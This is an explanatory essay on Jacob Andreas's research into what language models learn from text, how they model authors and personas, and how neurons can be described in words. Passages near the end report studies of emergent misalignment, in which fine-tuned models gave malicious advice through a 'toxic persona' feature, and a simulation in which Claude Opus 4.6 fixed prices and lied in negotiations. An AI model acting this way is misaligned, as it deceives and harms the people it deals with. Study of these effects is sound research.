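# Jacob Andreas on language models as models of agents, and on explaining neural networks in words

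## What can be learned from text alone: Andreas's work up to 2021

Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies what language models learn from text and how people can find out what goes on inside them. He received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018 and has taught at MIT since 2019. *Learning the language of machine learning* (Zewe, 2026), a profile from November 2026, describes him as a newly tenured associate professor whose group works on systems that learn from human guidance and can report accurately, in ordinary language, what they have learned. Much of that work bears on how much a system can learn about the world, and about the people who write, from text alone.

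A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. Formally, it is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where each x is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the words that actually came next in a large body of text. To generate text, a program picks a word from the distribution, adds it to the end and repeats.

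Today's language models are neural networks. They turn each word of their input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and recompute it at each layer using information from the other words. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. None of these numbers is labeled, so researchers need ways to find out what they represent. One way is to train a probe, a small separate model that reads a chosen property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the representations. Another is to make an intervention, which means changing a representation directly and checking whether the network's output changes as predicted.

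### The sceptical case in 2020

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to a communicative intent i. The intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. Listeners understand an expression by working out i from e, combining the conventional meaning of the words with guesses about the speaker's situation and state of mind. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argued that it cannot determine which i belongs to which e.

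Their best-known illustration has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, chatting by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the line and poses as one of the two. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, the octopus can only reply with a pleasantry that followed similar messages in the past, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help. In a second version, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs attached, is asked to run a program.

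Bender and Koller answered several objections in advance. They argued that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world. The representations inside a network do capture similarity of meaning, but they called this "only a weak reflection" of actual meaning. They conceded that real Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial access to meaning. This is arguably the weak point in their argument, since ordinary prose also pairs descriptions of a situation with reports of what people did next.

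Andreas was himself a co-author of a second sceptical paper that year, *Experience Grounds Language*. In it, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) sorted the data available to a learner into five "World Scopes": curated corpora, the written internet, perception, physical action and social life. Most research at the time was at the second level, and they thought it would stall there. Their slogan was that you can't learn language from the radio. For example, they asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A text model may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll, but a system that has handled all three objects can compare their texture, weight and peel.

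Bisk and colleagues made a less absolute case than Bender and Koller, based partly on how test scores changed as models grew. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. A model with 175 billion gained 8 points. Bisk and colleagues also wrote that data without real social interaction gives a model little reason to posit consistent identities or mental states, because doing so isn't an efficient way to improve its predictions. By 2022 Andreas was arguing nearly the opposite.

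### Reading the contents of a beaker

Language models of 2020 wrote fluently but often lost track of what a text had already said. Andreas (2024) illustrated this in *Language Models as World Models*, a summer-school lecture, with a story in which Janet plans to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, continued the story by having Janet say she would get Jack a top. Andreas added that newer models no longer fail on this example. The error could mean that GPT-3 only shuffled words, or that it kept a rough, faulty record of who owned what.

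In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for such a record and presented the results as an empirical response to arguments like Bender and Koller's. They borrowed from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats each sentence as an update to what the listener can take to be true. If a chest holds only a key, "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty, without mentioning the chest. An information state is the set of situations that the text so far allows, and in it every proposition is true, false or still unknown.

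Li and colleagues tested two small models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). In each, an encoder reads the text and produces the representations, and a decoder writes the continuation. The first dataset, Alchemy, consists of instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. Every text opens with the contents of each beaker, so a careful reader can work out the contents at any later point. The second, TextWorld, consists of transcripts of text adventure games, with 4,000 playthroughs from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from nine other worlds for testing. In these games some facts stay unknown, because the player has not yet opened the right door. They trained each model further on these texts to predict what comes next, and then froze it.

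Take the proposition "the chest is open". The same language model encodes that sentence, and averaging over its words gives a vector e. Averaging the representations at every mention of the chest in the story gives a second vector, h. The probe computes

score = eᵀ W h + b

once each for "true", "false" and "unknown", and the highest score wins. The weights W and b are the only things that training changes. For Alchemy the probe is a little simpler and picks the likeliest contents for each beaker. It also reads only the words of the opening description, which may by then be out of date on the page. Any news about the beaker must have reached those words through the encoder, which lets each word draw on later ones.

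The probe has to be this simple because a deep network might learn to follow the story by itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's abilities. A single linear map can do little more than translate what the language model already represents. The probe's accuracy still needs something to compare it with, so Li and colleagues ran several controls. The table gives the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects) for which every fact was correct, and the percentage of complete states with no errors.

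| Source of the answer | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, states | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Probe on a network trained only on the task texts | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
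| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the advantage comes from the original training on general text. T5 does nearly as well on single objects without any training on the beaker or adventure data, while a network trained only on that data does no better than guessing.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, summed this up by saying that the models encode facts about entities "with up to 97% accuracy". This correctly reports T5's result on TextWorld, which is 96.9%, or 97.6% when the probe reads only the last mention of each object. But it is the best of several figures and comes from the easier dataset, where guessing the most frequent state is already right for 82% of objects. For beakers, accuracy is about 75%, against 63% for assuming that nothing changed. These figures also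 count objects one at a time. At 96.9% each, the chance of getting about twenty independent objects or pairs all right is roughly 54%, which is what the table shows for complete states.

That last gap is more impressive than its size suggests. In the paper's error analysis, the probe on BART was wrong on 44.6% of the beakers whose contents had changed, while the guess that nothing has changed is wrong on all of them by definition. BART does keep a record of the beakers' contents, but the record is poor. The probe's error rate also rises with the length of the story, from 11.3% of beakers after one action to 33.4% after four.

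A successful probe shows that the representations contain the information and that a simple operation can extract it, but not that the model uses it. It also leaves open what kind of record the representations hold. In the 2024 lecture, Andreas accepted that they are probably something like a running pile of the text's statements about each object, with their implications. He said that on Alchemy, simply tracking whether some word such as "empty" has applied to a beaker achieves most of the probe's accuracy, though none of the shortcuts tried so far fully matches it. A failed probe shows even less. When Li and colleagues trained a full decoder in place of the linear probe, it recovered 53.5% of BART's complete Alchemy states instead of 7.6%, so much of the information may be present in a form that a linear map cannot extract.

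The intervention tests whether the model uses the state information in its representations. Li and colleagues wrote two texts that begin with the same description, but one ends by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They encoded both, then replaced the first text's representations of the words describing the second beaker with the matching ones from the second text. The resulting encoding doesn't correspond to any text given to the model. If the inserted vectors carry the second beaker's state, the decoder should write instructions consistent with both beakers being empty, so none should involve pouring from or mixing either one.

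The models' instructions mostly changed to match the edited representations. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions made sense with both beakers empty, up from 37.9% before the edit. With BART, 57.7% did, up from 20.4%. For the edited beaker alone, 84.5% of T5's instructions fitted a world where it was empty, nearly as many as when the text itself said it was empty (87.2%). The representations therefore causally affect what the models generate. But Andreas overstated this result in 2022 when he wrote that the edited models "never" gave instructions to pour out the emptied beaker. About one in six of T5's instructions and one in three of BART's still failed to fit, and the published figures do not show how many of those were attempts to pour from it. The test also used template-generated text so that scoring could be automatic.

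After this experiment, it looks hard to maintain that text-trained models handle only surface patterns, at least for toy worlds. Bender and Koller's own claim is harder to refute. Their octopus might well keep accurate track of which beaker is empty without being able to pick out a beaker on the beach, and in the experiment it was the researchers who used labelled states to tie the vectors to facts about beakers. Li and colleagues conceded that the coconut catapult involves a far richer world than a handful of containers. But they did show that prediction alone can lead a model to track unstated consequences, and Andreas would go on to attack the part of the 2020 scepticism that denied this.

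### Logical formulas for single neurons

A probe can only detect properties that researchers choose to test for. In a second line of work, Andreas instead started with a neuron and searched for a description that fits it. An earlier method, NetDissect, gives each neuron in an image network the single best label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "water". Mu and Andreas (2020) extended it in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* by letting the labels combine through AND, OR and NOT.

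Their main test case was a network that recognises scenes, with 512 neurons in the layer they studied, and a collection of images in which people had outlined 1,105 concepts pixel by pixel. For each neuron they marked the 0.5% of pixels with the highest activations as "on". A candidate formula also picks out a set of pixels, and the score is the overlap between the two sets:

IoU = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one of them)

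IoU stands for intersection over union. If a neuron is on at 100 pixels, a formula covers 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Trying every formula would take far too long, so the method uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each of them by one more concept, and keeps the ten best again, repeating until the formulas reach a set length, usually ten concepts.

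NetDissect labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The longer search returned a formula that scored 0.17 and covered bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, but not football fields. The formula makes it fairly clear that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer, the average score rose 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099. The fit was still weak, since a formula and its neuron typically overlapped on less than a tenth of the pixels that either one covered. Mu and Andreas read 128 of the formulas and judged that 69% of the neurons had learned some meaningful combination and that the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

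Some formulas were good enough to predict mistakes. One neuron that contributed to the label "swimming hole" fired for water that is not blue, and colouring the water blue in a photograph changed the network's answer to "grotto". In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a neuron fired whenever the second sentence contained "nobody", and inserting that word was enough to make the network wrongly report a contradiction. Mu and Andreas still warned against treating the formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

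Later work found further limitations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, pointed out that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaced beam search, which can miss the best formula, with a search guaranteed to find it. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such explanations, noted that the method needs images in which someone has already outlined each concept.

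The fixed list of concepts is the more serious restriction, because no search can return a concept that is missing from it. One neuron got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The connection is clear only from the pictures, where all three have vertical rails. The annotators had never outlined vertical rails, so a person had to supply the phrase. In 2022, Andreas and other colleagues published MILAN, a system meant to produce such phrases automatically.

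## The 2022 argument that language models infer who is writing

The 2022 paper in which Andreas broke with the scepticism of 2020 makes two claims, which he labelled C1 and C2:

- C1: while predicting the next word, current language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people who appear in it.
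- C2: these representations affect what the model predicts, in the same way that a person's state of mind affects what the person writes.

A system like this is an agent model, which predicts how someone's observations, inner states and words are related but need not be an agent itself. Andreas wrote that, in the contexts where this works, language models have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's motion planner does, and he avoided calling them human-like.

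The paper opens with stories that GPT-3 completed. In one, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt calls Pat a physicist, GPT-3 has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then adds that this is wrong. The example is weaker evidence about text-only training than it looks, because Andreas used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

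### How an author's mind gets into the statistics

The argument starts from the belief-desire-intention model, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D, which rank the states that the world might reach. From these the agent forms an intention I and acts on it. Some intentions are communicative, much as Bender and Koller used the word, and aim to get other people to act in a useful way. The resulting action is an utterance U. Andreas described a body of text as the product of three random draws, where "~" means "drawn from":

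(B, D) ~ p_agent: an author comes from the population, with beliefs and desires

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D): the author forms a communicative intention that fits them

U ~ p_utterance(· | I): the author puts the intention into words

The training data contain only the utterances. But consider what it takes to continue a text well. By a standard identity of probability,

p(next words | text so far) = Σ p(author | text so far) × p(next words | author, text so far)

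where the sum runs over every kind of author who might be writing. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, yet a plausible continuation depends on what else such a person would believe. A good predictor therefore has to behave as if it had worked out who is writing.

The identity holds for any accurate predictor, including one that stores nothing resembling an author, so we can't use it to determine how a network makes its predictions. C1 is the further, empirical claim that real networks represent something about the author, and only probes and interventions can test it.

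Andreas also concluded that a language model as a whole has no single set of beliefs, because the people who wrote its training data disagree with one another. Beliefs exist only for the authors that the model simulates in a given context. When the model starts a text, it has not settled on any of these authors. If it happens to generate the word "sentient", that word helps determine which author it goes on to simulate.

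### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type-A authors believe one set of propositions, type-B authors believe a different set, and type-O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. The three types are equally common. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small language model on them, with no information about who wrote which. The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. Here the summary was 512 numbers long.

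The paper requires only that the A and B sets differ. To see how much a reader could infer, add the assumption that they are equal in size, with n propositions each, and have none in common. Also assume that authors choose at random, with repeats allowed. A type-A author then writes any given A-proposition with probability 1/n, a type-O author with probability 1/(2n), and a type-B author never does. After five A-propositions in a row, the relative weights are 1 for type A, (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 for type O and 0 for type B. The chance of a type-A author is

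1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33, or about 97%.

The probability that the next proposition will come from set A is 65/66, up from 1/2 at the start of an article. If one of the five had come from set B, the author would have to be type O.

Even a perfect reader makes some mistakes at this point. It gets every type-A and type-B author right, but it misjudges a type-O author whose first five propositions all happen to come from the same set. This has a probability of 2/32, or 1/16. The best possible accuracy, averaged over the three types, is therefore

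(1 + 1 + 15/16) / 3 = 47/48, or about 97.9%.

Andreas's linear probe of the LSTM's state at the fifth token identified the author of new articles with 98% accuracy. Under the added assumption, this is close to the maximum possible accuracy.

The articles the model generated were also individually coherent. About 31% fitted a type-A author, 33% fitted a type-B author, and the other 36% fitted only type O. To test C2, Andreas set the LSTM's starting state to the average of its states on type-A articles. This raised the share of type-A articles to 89%, and the rest were type O.

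These results are clear, but in such a simple setup "the author" is nearly the same thing as a simple fact about the text. The best guess depends only on whether the article so far contains A-propositions, B-propositions or both. A network that tracked only whether each kind had appeared would pass both tests. Andreas could fairly reply that his claim needs no more than this, since he defined a belief as a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. Still, the experiment can't show that networks infer anything more complex when the text has more complex authors.

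### Intentions, beliefs and desires in real models

Andreas's evidence on intentions came from a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted whether a review's rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at its highest or lowest value made the model write favourable or hostile reviews. Andreas noted that the generated reviews contained serious grammatical errors, and he expected finer-grained intentions to require a better command of syntax.

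Andreas's evidence about beliefs came from his experiment with Li and Nye on beakers and adventure games. He acknowledged that other researchers had found models unreliable at tracking entities when a text contains negation or distractors, and that a purely syntactic model might still explain the results.

As evidence about desires, Andreas used TruthfulQA, a 2022 test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. Its questions are about urban legends and common misunderstandings, and were chosen so that the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. A "helpful" prompt said that the answers came from a Professor Smith, who had deliberated carefully, and that the aim was to be truthful. This raised the share of truthful answers to 58%. A "harmful"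 prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt gave any information about the test questions, so the models must have been able to produce some correct answers that they did not give by default. But Andreas pointed out that 42% of answers were still wrong with the helpful prompt.

A simpler account fits each case fairly well. Favourable words tend to follow favourable words, so a neuron that tracked the tone of the text would behave much like one that represented a reviewer's attitude. In the beaker and adventure texts, the narrator's beliefs always match the truth, so a record of the world would look the same as a record of the narrator's beliefs. TruthfulQA is the weakest support for C1, because Lin and colleagues changed the prompt and scored the answers without examining any representations. Their helpful prompt changed both the example answers and the stated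 goal, so either change might explain the result.

A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the three cases tests how beliefs and desires jointly produce an intention, the step that makes the belief-desire-intention model a model of agents. Andreas acknowledged that the experiments show "narrow slices" of an agent's state instead of general-purpose representations, and that all of them used English. The cases support C1 and C2 as he worded them, but that support depends heavily on the words "sometimes" and "partial".

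Later work on truthfulness is harder to explain by tone alone. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group similar authors into personas, some more truthful than others, and use these personas to tell true statements from false ones. They thanked Andreas for his input. They found that training a model on one set of facts can make it more truthful about unrelated ones. One would expect this if the training changed the model's estimate of what kind of person is answering.

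### Simulators and role-play

Other writers reached similar views at about the same time. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described a chatbot as an improvising actor. They refined this with an idea from the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 had described language models as simulators. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. It produces characters, or simulacra, that appear to have them, and every character that fits the conversation so far remains possible.

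They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it and eventually gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so no object had been chosen in advance. Similarly, after five A-propositions, an ideal model of the encyclopedia in effect gives odds of 32 to 1 on who the author is, rather than selecting one.

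Shanahan and colleagues agree with Andreas that a language model has no single set of beliefs, but they took no position on whether it represents its characters internally. They wanted a vocabulary for talking about chatbots without treating them as people. No experiment on a network's internals could count against their account, which makes it safer but less informative. C2, by contrast, would be in doubt if editing a model's representations of the author never changed the text. Most work on personas since 2025 has taken this riskier approach and studied models' internals.

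### When training gives the model one character

The assistants people use in 2026 have been through post-training, a second stage of training in which developers reward replies that suit a helpful, honest assistant. If every reply now has the same author, perhaps the model no longer has to infer who is writing.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argued that language models still infer who is writing after post-training. In their view, a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They did not claim the idea was original and cited Andreas's 2022 paper twice. They suggested asking what sort of character would give the reply in a training example, because training on that example makes the Assistant more like that character.

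This helps explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on code with deliberate security holes, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice in several fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

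Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's original training data and compared the features before and after the model was fine-tuned on bad advice. They then added or subtracted the features whose activation had increased most, to see which ones controlled the behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect was one they called "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

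This is a much better test of C1 and C2 than the sentiment neuron, because the feature links a kind of speaker in the original text to a wide range of later behaviour. Wang and colleagues cited the sentiment neuron study and Joshi and colleagues, but not Andreas. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four openly available models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by adding single features. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins, they found stories about villains and domination. These matches suggest, but don't prove, that the models learned the features from such texts.

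Marks and colleagues described further evidence from a method called inoculation prompting. If the user's request in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned, even though the code is essentially the same. When the user has asked for insecure code, writing it suggests obedience rather than malice. The request's large effect would be hard to explain if training only taught the model to imitate code.

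In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters by having three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaging each model's activations over its replies in each role. These averages varied most along a direction running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was at the professional end. For one model, they could repeat the analysis on the version from before post-training, and the directions were nearly identical. So the space of characters seems to come from the pretraining text, and post-training seems to place the Assistant within it.

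In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their default Assistant persona when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Prompts that asked for a harmful persona got harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, while the same kinds of harmful question without the persona got them at most 4.5% of the time. Andreas had warned in 2022 that people could prompt models to simulate users with malign intentions, and that better methods for setting a model's goals might make this worse.

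Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold the character steady. If h is the list of activations at some layer, v is the direction towards the Assistant and τ is a minimum value, they replaced h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along v. Nothing changes if that value is already above τ. Otherwise the formula raises it to τ. With the best settings, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. That is strong support for C2 in trained assistants. It supports C1 less directly, because a role such as "consultant" bundles together style, knowledge and values, and the experiment doesn't separate beliefs from desires.

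Post-training seems to weaken Andreas's 2022 claim that a language model as a whole has no beliefs or preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign either a pleasant task or a harmful one, then had the model continue the user's words. It wrote the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model from before post-training usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced what the model wrote for the user. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, similarly found that a single inferred degree of belief helps to predict how highly capable models answer new prompts. These findings don't contradict what Andreas wrote about models trained on the text of many people who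 disagree, but "no single set of beliefs" now looks like a poor description of a finished assistant.

It is less clear how freely such assistants can still take on other characters. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) restates the 2022 argument almost exactly, with the model inferring a hidden speaker state from the dialogue, and argues that post-training removes this flexibility. But *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that a classifier identified which of 43 assigned personas had written a post 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. Both can be right, because playing a part on instruction is easier than inferring one from context. The classifier may also have relied more on what each persona talks about than on how it thinks.

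### The predicted limits, four years later

Andreas expected the technology to limit how well language models could model agents. In 2022 a model could process a few thousand tokens (words or word-pieces) at once, far too few to specify everything a person believes and wants. A transformer, the standard design for language models, also performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning algorithms may need to search for longer on harder problems. Models could write out intermediate steps on a "scratchpad", but he objected that this used up space needed to describe the agent. He concluded that long-term memory, planning and continuous perception would require new modelling techniques.

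The reasoning models and agents of late 2026 have overcome much of this while mostly keeping the transformer. They can read far longer inputs, which makes scratchpads practical, and developers train them with reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before they answer. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, so the total is no longer fixed in advance. Agents also keep notes in files and carry out long tasks with tools. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. Andreas was right about what a single pass through the network can't do, but he underestimated how much the same kind of network could do with more context and different training. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning could also count as the sort of new technique he was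 asking for.

More training of this kind could eventually make his account less accurate, if it teaches models to pursue goals without simulating a character. Marks and colleagues considered this plausible, though they had not noticed their own account becoming less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Stronger agents don't necessarily satisfy both claims either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models navigate grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs from probes and from the agents' own reports, and inferred from behaviour how much the agents valued each action. The agents often represented the state of the world and the value of their options more reliably than they acted on them. These beliefs concern the agent's surroundings, not an author's mind, but the agents had the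 information that C1 predicts without reliably showing the behaviour that C2 predicts, which is the pattern that would most weaken Andreas's argument.

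## Describing neurons in words, and agents that run the experiments, 2022 to 2026

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). MILAN describes neurons in image-processing networks in ordinary English, whereas the earlier logical formulas drew on a fixed list of concepts. Evan Hernandez, an MIT PhD student, was the first author and Andreas the last, a position that usually goes to a senior supervisor in computer science.

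### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN first runs a large collection of images through the network and keeps the 15 that activate the neuron most strongly. It then masks each image except where the neuron's activation is in its top 1%. The regions left visible are the neuron's exemplar set, E. A captioning model proposes up to 50 descriptions of what the regions have in common, and MILAN picks the description d with the highest score:

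score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary neuron. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions, which measures how much more likely the description becomes given the regions. That version produces clumsy English because it penalises common words like "the" too heavily, so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

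An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs' faces, and people would describe its regions as "object" with probability 0.10 and as "dog faces" with probability 0.05. An ordinary captioning system would choose "object". But suppose people also use "object" for 8% of all neurons, and "dog faces" for only 0.1%. With natural logarithms, the scores are

"object": log 0.10 − 0.2 × log 0.08 ≈ −1.80

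"dog faces": log 0.05 − 0.2 × log 0.001 ≈ −1.61

so MILAN chooses "dog faces". The preference for specific labels is mild. "Dog faces" is 80 times rarer than "object", but with λ at 0.2 this is worth only a factor of 80^0.2, or about 2.4.

To train the captioning model, Hernandez and colleagues showed online workers exemplar sets from about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. Three people described each set, giving 60,000 descriptions. *CoSy* notes that MILAN's dependence on a purpose-built dataset limits its use on other tasks.

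They then tested MILAN on networks left out of its training, using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 against human descriptions on four networks. The same captioning model without the p(d) term scored 0.27 to 0.34, NetDissect 0.21 to 0.25, and the logical formulas 0.01 to 0.03. The comparison puts the formulas at a disadvantage because they don't read like human writing. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Hernandez and colleagues treated the scores as a sanity check and argued that the real test was whether the labels were useful.

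### Three uses for the labels

Hernandez and colleagues first used their neuron labels to analyse ResNet-18, an image classifier. They labelled every neuron, then deleted neurons 2% at a time in an order based on the wording of the labels. Accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose labels contained many adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted neurons at random. Neurons whose labels joined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", mattered less than average.

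They also audited 12 classifiers trained on a version of the ImageNet photo collection with all faces blurred for privacy. They searched MILAN's labels for words like "face" and "nose", then checked the matching neurons by hand. The classifiers still had 142 neurons that responded to unblurred faces, a third fewer than the 213 in the same designs trained on ordinary photos. A few seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

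The third use was editing. They trained a classifier on images of ten kinds of object, with the correct answer written in the corner of half of the images, and tested it on images with a random answer written there. Its accuracy was 58.8%, against 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN labelled 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as responding to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when the misleading images were used to decide when to stop deleting. Without using those images to decide, the gain was 3.1 points, a little over a quarter of the accuracy lost to the misleading text.

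### Doubts about the labels

The group later became more critical of this kind of label. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) wrote that such methods were useful almost only for generating hypotheses, because the labels covered a limited set of inputs, were often imprecise, and couldn't be relied on as causal descriptions without further experiments. MILAN produces a single label from 15 images. If they all show animals on grass, it can't test an image of grass without an animal to see whether the animal matters. The images also don't show what the neuron does at lower activations, or how it affects the network's output.

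Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a similar method for text. Researchers at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Huang and colleagues read each explanation as two separate claims:

- The neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the concept, and on no others.
- The neuron is part of the causal path by which the concept affects the model's behaviour, so intervening on it should change that behaviour.

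Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first claim and "little to no causal efficacy" on the second. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether single neurons are the right thing to explain. They did not test MILAN, but the same two questions apply to its labels, and agreement with human captions does not settle either one.

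### Testing the explainers on known functions

Nobody knows the correct descriptions of a trained network's neurons, so a wrong one can easily go unnoticed. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND* (function interpretation and description), therefore wrote over 2,000 functions whose workings they knew, and had language models describe each function from its inputs and outputs alone. About 1,000 functions take numbers, 1,000 take strings of letters, and the rest imitate parts of a language model. Some have exceptions that are easy to miss, such as a function that returns the capital of any country outside South America. They imitated neurons that respond to a concept by having Vicuna-13B, an open language model, rate how closely each input word was related to the concept.

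Their new method was an agent, a language model that chose its own inputs and used the results to decide what to try next. In one run, GPT-4 investigated a function for road transport. It started with six unrelated words, and the function returned 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for "cat" and "house". It then tried "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001), suggested that the concept might be transport, and got 0.98 for "bus" but almost zero for "boat". After one more round, with words such as "motorcycle" and "submarine", it described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

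GPT-4 could also collect the right data but misread it. One numeric function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 measured the drop there, then reported that it happened between −6 and 0.

For numeric functions, the agent also had to write code g that reproduced the true function f, and it succeeded if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

where E is the average over the tested range. GPT-4 managed this for 33% of numeric functions, and its code reproduced 23% of the string functions. To score descriptions in words, Schwettmann and colleagues gave a second language model the description and three examples, and it had to pick the one that came from the function. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows GPT-4's success rates.

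| Method | Concepts | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing all its own inputs | 56% | 78% |
| Description from fixed examples, as in MILAN | 89% | 74% |
| Agent given the fixed examples first | 89% | 92% |

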